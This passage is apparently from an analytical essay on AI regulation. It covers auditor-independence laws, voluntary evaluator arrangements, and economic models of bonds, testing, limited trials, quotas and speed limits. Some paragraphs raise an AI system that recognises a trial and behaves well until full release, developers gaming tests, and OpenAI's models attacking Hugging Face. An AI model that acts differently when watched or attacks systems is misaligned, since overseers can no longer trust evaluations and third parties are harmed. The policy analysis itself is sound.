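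A companion law, AB 1405 (text at CalMatters, 2026), regulates anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law. From 2029 such auditors must register with the state, which can investigate complaints and remove them from its register. An auditor may not review its own work or seek a job with the developer during an audit, and its report must disclose any gaps in its access. Legislators removed a rule that would also have barred auditors from joining a developer for 12 months after an audit. An auditor can therefore write a favourable report and then accept a job with the company it audited. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period to prevent such moves.

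Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five private verifiers for a pilot programme, which a policy institute will evaluate, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Weil says certification will help a company in court but won't fully protect it.

The remaining arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators can find things a visitor would miss. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring only because the company let them examine its internal systems. But an evaluator that depends on an invitation may hesitate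 to publish findings that could keep it from being invited back.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central fund | Engineers who repeat some measurements |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | State officials receive a redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer | Developer, at a reasonable rate | State agency, which can end a designation or registration |
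| Connecticut pilot | Company, from up to five approved verifiers | Usually the company | State department approves verifiers, and an institute studies the pilot |
| White House accord | No law decides | No law decides | No law decides |
| Embedded evaluators | Company decides whom to admit | No law decides | No law decides |

The American laws forbid the crudest conflicts, such as a fee that depends on passing, but they let developers drop a strict auditor the following year. Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so legislators have time to let the state assign the auditors and pay them from fees collected from developers. They could also fund a second team to repeat some of the work. Neither change would require officials to judge for themselves whether a model is safe.

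## What can a regulator do when developers cannot be sorted?

Sorting fails when safe and unsafe developers do not differ enough in what they pay or risk. In the permit scheme, each unit of required work cost a safe developer 1 and an unsafe one 2.5. If it cost the unsafe developer only 1.25, the regulator would have to require 80 units to keep it out, which would use up everything society gains from a safe release. If the difference were any smaller, the regulator would do better to refuse everyone.

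Sorting also fails when developers do not know whether their own systems are safe. A developer that wrongly believes its system is safe will choose the menu option meant for safe developers, so the regulator can infer from developers' choices what they believe, but not whether their systems are safe.

### Honest mistakes

Under the bond of 500 from the section on liability, an unsafe developer expects to lose 100, so it stays out. One that wrongly puts its accident risk at 2% expects to lose 10, so it releases. If a share m of unsafe developers makes this mistake, society gains 40 − 50m per developer, which falls to zero when four in five are mistaken. A larger bond doesn't help, because the 5,000 needed to deter the mistaken developers would also deter the safe ones, since both believe their risk is 2%. Society also loses 80 whenever a safe developer wrongly thinks it is unsafe and stays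 out.

A test examines the system itself, so it can catch a fault that the developer doesn't know about. Suppose the regulator gives up on sorting developers, tests every system and approves those that pass. Safe systems pass 95% of the time, while unsafe ones pass 20% of the time, or 70% if developers game the test.

| Policy | Average gain to society per developer |
|---|---|
| Approve everyone | −10 |
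| Refuse everyone | 0 |
| Test everyone, with gaming | 3 |
| Test everyone, without gaming | 28 |
| Full information | 40 |

These figures exclude the cost of testing, so the test is worth running only if it costs less than 28 per developer, or less than 3 if developers game it. If gaming let more than 76% of unsafe developers pass, the regulator should ignore the results and refuse everyone.

Without gaming or test costs, testing every developer does better than the bond if m, the share of unsafe developers that mistakenly believe their systems are safe, exceeds 24%. Using both yields 38 − 10m. The bond deters developers that know they are unsafe, which have the most reason to game the test. Developers that believe their systems are safe expect to pass without gaming, and the test stops four in five of those that are wrong.

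### Taxing an optimist

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator that thinks AI is riskier than developers do and cannot see how optimistic each developer is. In their model, neither the regulator nor the developers know how much harm the system will do. They disagree honestly until evidence arrives, and no one is hiding a known danger.

A tax equal to the harm a system actually causes works perfectly if both sides agree about the risk. It fails if the developer is too optimistic, for the same reason the bond does. An unsafe developer that believes it is safe expects to pay 20 in tax instead of 200, so it releases the system.

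The regulator could instead base the charge on its own estimate of the expected harm. Developers would then pay the same however optimistic they are about accidents. If half of developers are safe, the charge would be 110 and nobody would release a system. That is the right result if the regulator can only approve or refuse, but nobody would learn which systems were safe. Guerreiro and colleagues show that optimism causes a further problem once the regulator can also allow a limited trial.

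### How large should a trial be?

Their preferred rule has two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system is safe enough for immediate release. If it isn't, the regulator caps the number of users for a trial period. Everyone then sees the trial's results, and the regulator either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

A larger trial is more likely to reveal the risks, but it also exposes more people to them. Let N be the number of potential users, κ the number that would reveal the risks for certain, and α a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when small trials are more informative. A trial with n users then succeeds with probability (n/κ)^α. When the regulator expects more harm than benefit from immediate release, the best trial size is

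n = κ·(α·Λ·N/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ.

Here Λ is the expected value per user of being able to decide later with better information, divided by the expected net harm per user during the trial.

In the running example, suppose the benefits and harms of a release are spread evenly over ten years. A year of full release is then worth 8 to society if the system is safe and −10 if it is unsafe. A trial takes the first year, and its chance of revealing the developer's type is the square root of the share of users who take part (α = 1/2 and κ = N). If the trial reveals nothing, the regulator refuses further release.

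| Share of safe developers | Users in the best trial | Chance that it reveals the type | Average gain | Gain with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 20% | 0.4 | 4 |
| 10% | 19% | 44% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 8 | 16 |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 35 | 40 |

In the last two rows, the best trial is a provisional release to everyone. When half of developers are safe, releasing a system to everyone for a year loses society only 1 on average, while learning the developer's type is worth 36 over the remaining nine years. A trial is worthwhile in every row, partly because Guerreiro and colleagues leave out the fixed costs of running one. If those costs were included, the regulator would refuse some systems without a trial.

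Taxing developers for expected harm leads optimistic ones to run trials that are too large. Suppose that 10% of developers are safe, so the regulator wants a trial with 19% of users, and that it charges developers for the harm it expects at each stage. A developer that also puts its chance of being safe at 10% will choose the right size. One that puts its chance at 20% thinks the trial is twice as likely to lead to a profitable release, so it chooses 77% of users. To correct this, the regulator would need to add a surcharge proportional to the size of the trial, at a rate of 8.2 for a full year's use. For a developer that puts its chance at 50%, the rate would have to be 32.8. The regulator can't set individual rates by asking developers how optimistic they are, because they would all claim to be pessimists, and any single rate would be wrong for most of them.

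A cap of 19% works for all these developers because each wants a trial at least that large. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what any of them believes. It also doesn't have to commit in advance, because at each stage it does what it thinks best. In the permit scheme, by contrast, it had to impose a burden even after learning that only safe developers had applied.

The result against taxes applies to taxes charged at a constant rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax could match the cap if it confiscated the revenue of any developer whose trial was not the right size, but such a tax is effectively a cap. The cap also works when developers have too little money to pay for the harm they cause.

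The rule proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues reaches the social optimum only as the regulator judges it, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, the outcome will reflect that mistake. They also accept that liability works better when developers know much more than the regulator and the two sides broadly agree about the risks. The choice between a bond and a mandatory trial therefore depends partly on whether developers are better informed than the regulator or only more optimistic.

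### What can a trial reveal?

A trial cannot rely on accidents to identify unsafe systems. In the example, only about one unsafe system in 50 would cause a serious accident even in a year of full release, so a year without one raises the chance that a system is safe only from 50% to 50.5%. To justify the figures in the table, a trial would have to produce better evidence, such as near misses, attempts at misuse or logs of what the system did when nobody was watching closely.

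Guerreiro and colleagues allow for harms that emerge slowly by letting the harm in the trial differ from the long-run harm, but they assume that the difference averages out to zero. That assumption would fail for a system that recognises a trial and behaves well until its full release. The trial would always understate the long-run harm, and a larger trial of the same kind might only make the regulator more confident in the wrong estimate.

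They point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of a limited release, and say that many people found the idea implausible when they first presented the paper. The project shows that a company may restrict a model voluntarily. It is weaker evidence that trials provide useful information, because the selected companies were using the model to strengthen their defences. Their experience may reveal little about what the general public, or criminals, would do with it.

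Financial regulators have more experience with mandatory limits. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea, and the European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. A badly designed payment app can usually be withdrawn before it has hurt many people, but this may not be true of an AI system.

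### When nobody can undo a release

The two-stage rule depends on the regulator's power to withdraw a system after release. If release is permanent, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should approve a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise. In the example, where half of developers are safe, the regulator would then refuse everyone and society would gain 0. The power to withdraw a system after a year is therefore worth 35 per developer. If withdrawal failed for one unsafe system in five, provisional release would gain 26 per developer instead of 35.

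A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access to it, but nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them. A trial with open weights could therefore be as irreversible as a full release, even if only a few people receive them at first.

In an intermediate case, a regulator may be unable to take a system away from existing users but still able to stop it spreading to new ones. If the other assumptions stay the same, the best plan is to start with about a quarter of users and let the rest in only if the trial shows the system is safe. Society gains about 11 per developer, far less than with a power to withdraw but more than from refusing everyone. This assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. If a single user could cause a catastrophe, starting with a quarter of them would give little protection.

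### Caps for developers that learn in private

In the trials so far, the regulator sees the results. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the developer instead learns privately as it scales up a technology that nobody can scale back down. Scale might mean the computation used in training or the number of users. Unlike an overconfident developer, this one starts with the same belief as the regulator about whether the technology is beneficial, but at any given level of confidence it wants to scale up further than the regulator does. The regulator also has no idea what the developer might learn, or how fast.

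Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case. The worst case is the pattern of private learning that would harm the regulator most, among all patterns consistent with the shared starting belief.

In an invented example, a developer gains 1 per unit of scale if its technology is beneficial and loses 1 per unit if it is harmful. Society has the same gains and losses, plus an extra loss equal to the square of the scale if the technology is harmful. The developer and the regulator both think the technology is 60% likely to be beneficial, and the largest possible scale is 100.

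A tax of 0.3 per unit can fail to stop a developer from scaling up, even if the developer initially expects to gain only 0.2 per unit before tax. Suppose the developer privately runs a check that would expose a harmful technology 23% of the time, and the check finds nothing. The developer's confidence that the technology is harmless rises from 60% to 66%, and its expected gain rises to 0.32 per unit. This exceeds the tax, so it scales up to 100 units. Society's expected loss is then more than 3,300, even after counting the tax.

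Koh and Sanguanmoo use "weak optimism" to mean that the developer is confident enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop. Under a constant tax rate, the most damaging pattern of learning is one in which bad news might arrive at any time and its absence makes the developer just confident enough to continue. This is plausible when harm comes from rare disasters, because each month without one is mildly reassuring.

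The best rule is a fixed fee and a hard quota, with no tax per unit below the quota. In the example, the quota is half a unit and the fee is 0.1, which equals what the developer expects to earn if it learns nothing. The fee guarantees society an average gain of at least 0.1, whatever the developer learns. The developer has to stop at the quota however confident it is, but it can stop earlier if it gets bad news. When it does, the regulator would also want to stop, because the developer always wants to go further than the regulator. A tax on each unit could make the developer abandon a technology that was still worth pursuing.

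The quota also stops developers with excellent private evidence of safety. The regulator can't make an exception for them, because a weakly optimistic developer would claim the same evidence. But it can raise or lower the quota as it learns more itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive quota is the best rule when rules are judged by their worst case across everything the developer might know that the regulator doesn't. The quota should respond only to the regulator's own beliefs, so a regulator that lacks the expertise to update them will hold back good technologies for longer than necessary.

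### Limits on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds the possibility of learning about a technology by waiting, for instance while researchers study systems already in use. The best rule then caps how far the developer may scale up by each date, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives.

The regulator sets as a limit the path it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. The developer may go more slowly, but would do so only if waiting for news seemed worth the delay. Caution is worth even more to society, which cares relatively more about the harms, so a slower developer never leaves society worse off on average than the regulator's own path would.

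The worst case in this paper covers both what the developer might learn and what it might want. The developer may ignore part of the harm or gain more than its share of the benefits, and the regulator doesn't need to know how much. The guarantee doesn't cover a developer that systematically misjudges the evidence, although a hard limit would still restrain it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when there are finitely many possible scales, the speed limit is the only one of the rules with this guarantee that the regulator will always want to keep. Under any of the others, the regulator would at some point have reason to switch to a rule that did at least as well in every case and better in some. This matters for an agency that can't bind its successors. The proof still holds if researchers can find ways to reduce the harm over time, which is another reason to go slowly.

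A cap limits scale, which outsiders can measure more easily than safety. But regulators often don't know which models a company runs internally, and a cap on public users would not cover those. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026 they wrote that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm and that a 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face the following month, and a regulator using an adaptive limit would have had to decide how much to tighten it.

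### When the regulator can only listen

Some regulators cannot charge developers, commit to a rule or learn from a trial. They have to decide after hearing what companies say. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows that more competition can leave such a regulator less informed.

In one model, an incumbent dominates the existing market, and several newcomers hope to displace it with a new technology. The companies know how good every new product would be, while the regulator knows only the probabilities. If the regulator approves the technology, the best product takes the whole market. The newcomers earn nothing without approval, so any newcomer that would win asks for approval even if its product is harmful, and the regulator can learn nothing about quality from the request.

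The incumbent has something to lose, so it asks for approval only if it would win the new market with a better product than its current one. The regulator can therefore trust its request. But the incumbent also keeps quiet about good innovations that would put it out of business, and it does this more often when it has more rivals.

Suppose each company's new product has an even chance of being better than the existing one, and the regulator refuses approval unless the incumbent asks for it.

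| Number of companies | Chance that the best new product is an improvement | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

As the technology becomes more promising, the regulator becomes less likely to approve it. Callander and Li compare this to FM radio in the 1930s. The dominant broadcaster, RCA, told the American regulator that FM would interfere with existing radio stations and with television. The regulator imposed heavy restrictions on FM, and the public waited more than a decade for the better technology.

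This pattern holds only up to a threshold number of companies. Above it, the best product is so likely to be good that the regulator approves by default and refuses only if no company, including the incumbent, asks for approval. If none asks, the regulator can infer that the incumbent would win the new market but still prefers the old one. Some harmful innovations now get through, whereas none did below the threshold. With ten companies, the regulator blocks only one harmful innovation in ten, because in the other nine cases a newcomer asks for approval. Harmful innovations become rarer as the number of companies grows, but Callander and Li note that this may not hold if all the products share the same uncertainty. AI models may well share it, since their developers use similar methods.

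The theory also relies on companies staying silent when they have nothing to gain. With three or more companies, there is another equilibrium in which they all tell the truth and the regulator ignores any company that disagrees with the rest. Callander and Li set this aside because it requires companies to lobby for their rivals' benefit. A leading AI developer may also differ from the theory's incumbent, since it often has more to gain from the next model than to lose on the current one. Its advice would then be no more informative than a newcomer's.

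Below the threshold, the regulator in this model would do best to give the incumbent a monopoly, because the incumbent could then be candid without fear of being displaced. Callander and Li look for milder remedies, such as delaying competition. For AI, even a delay would give one company a protected market in return for advice that nobody could check. A regulator that can run tests or limited trials has better ways to learn.
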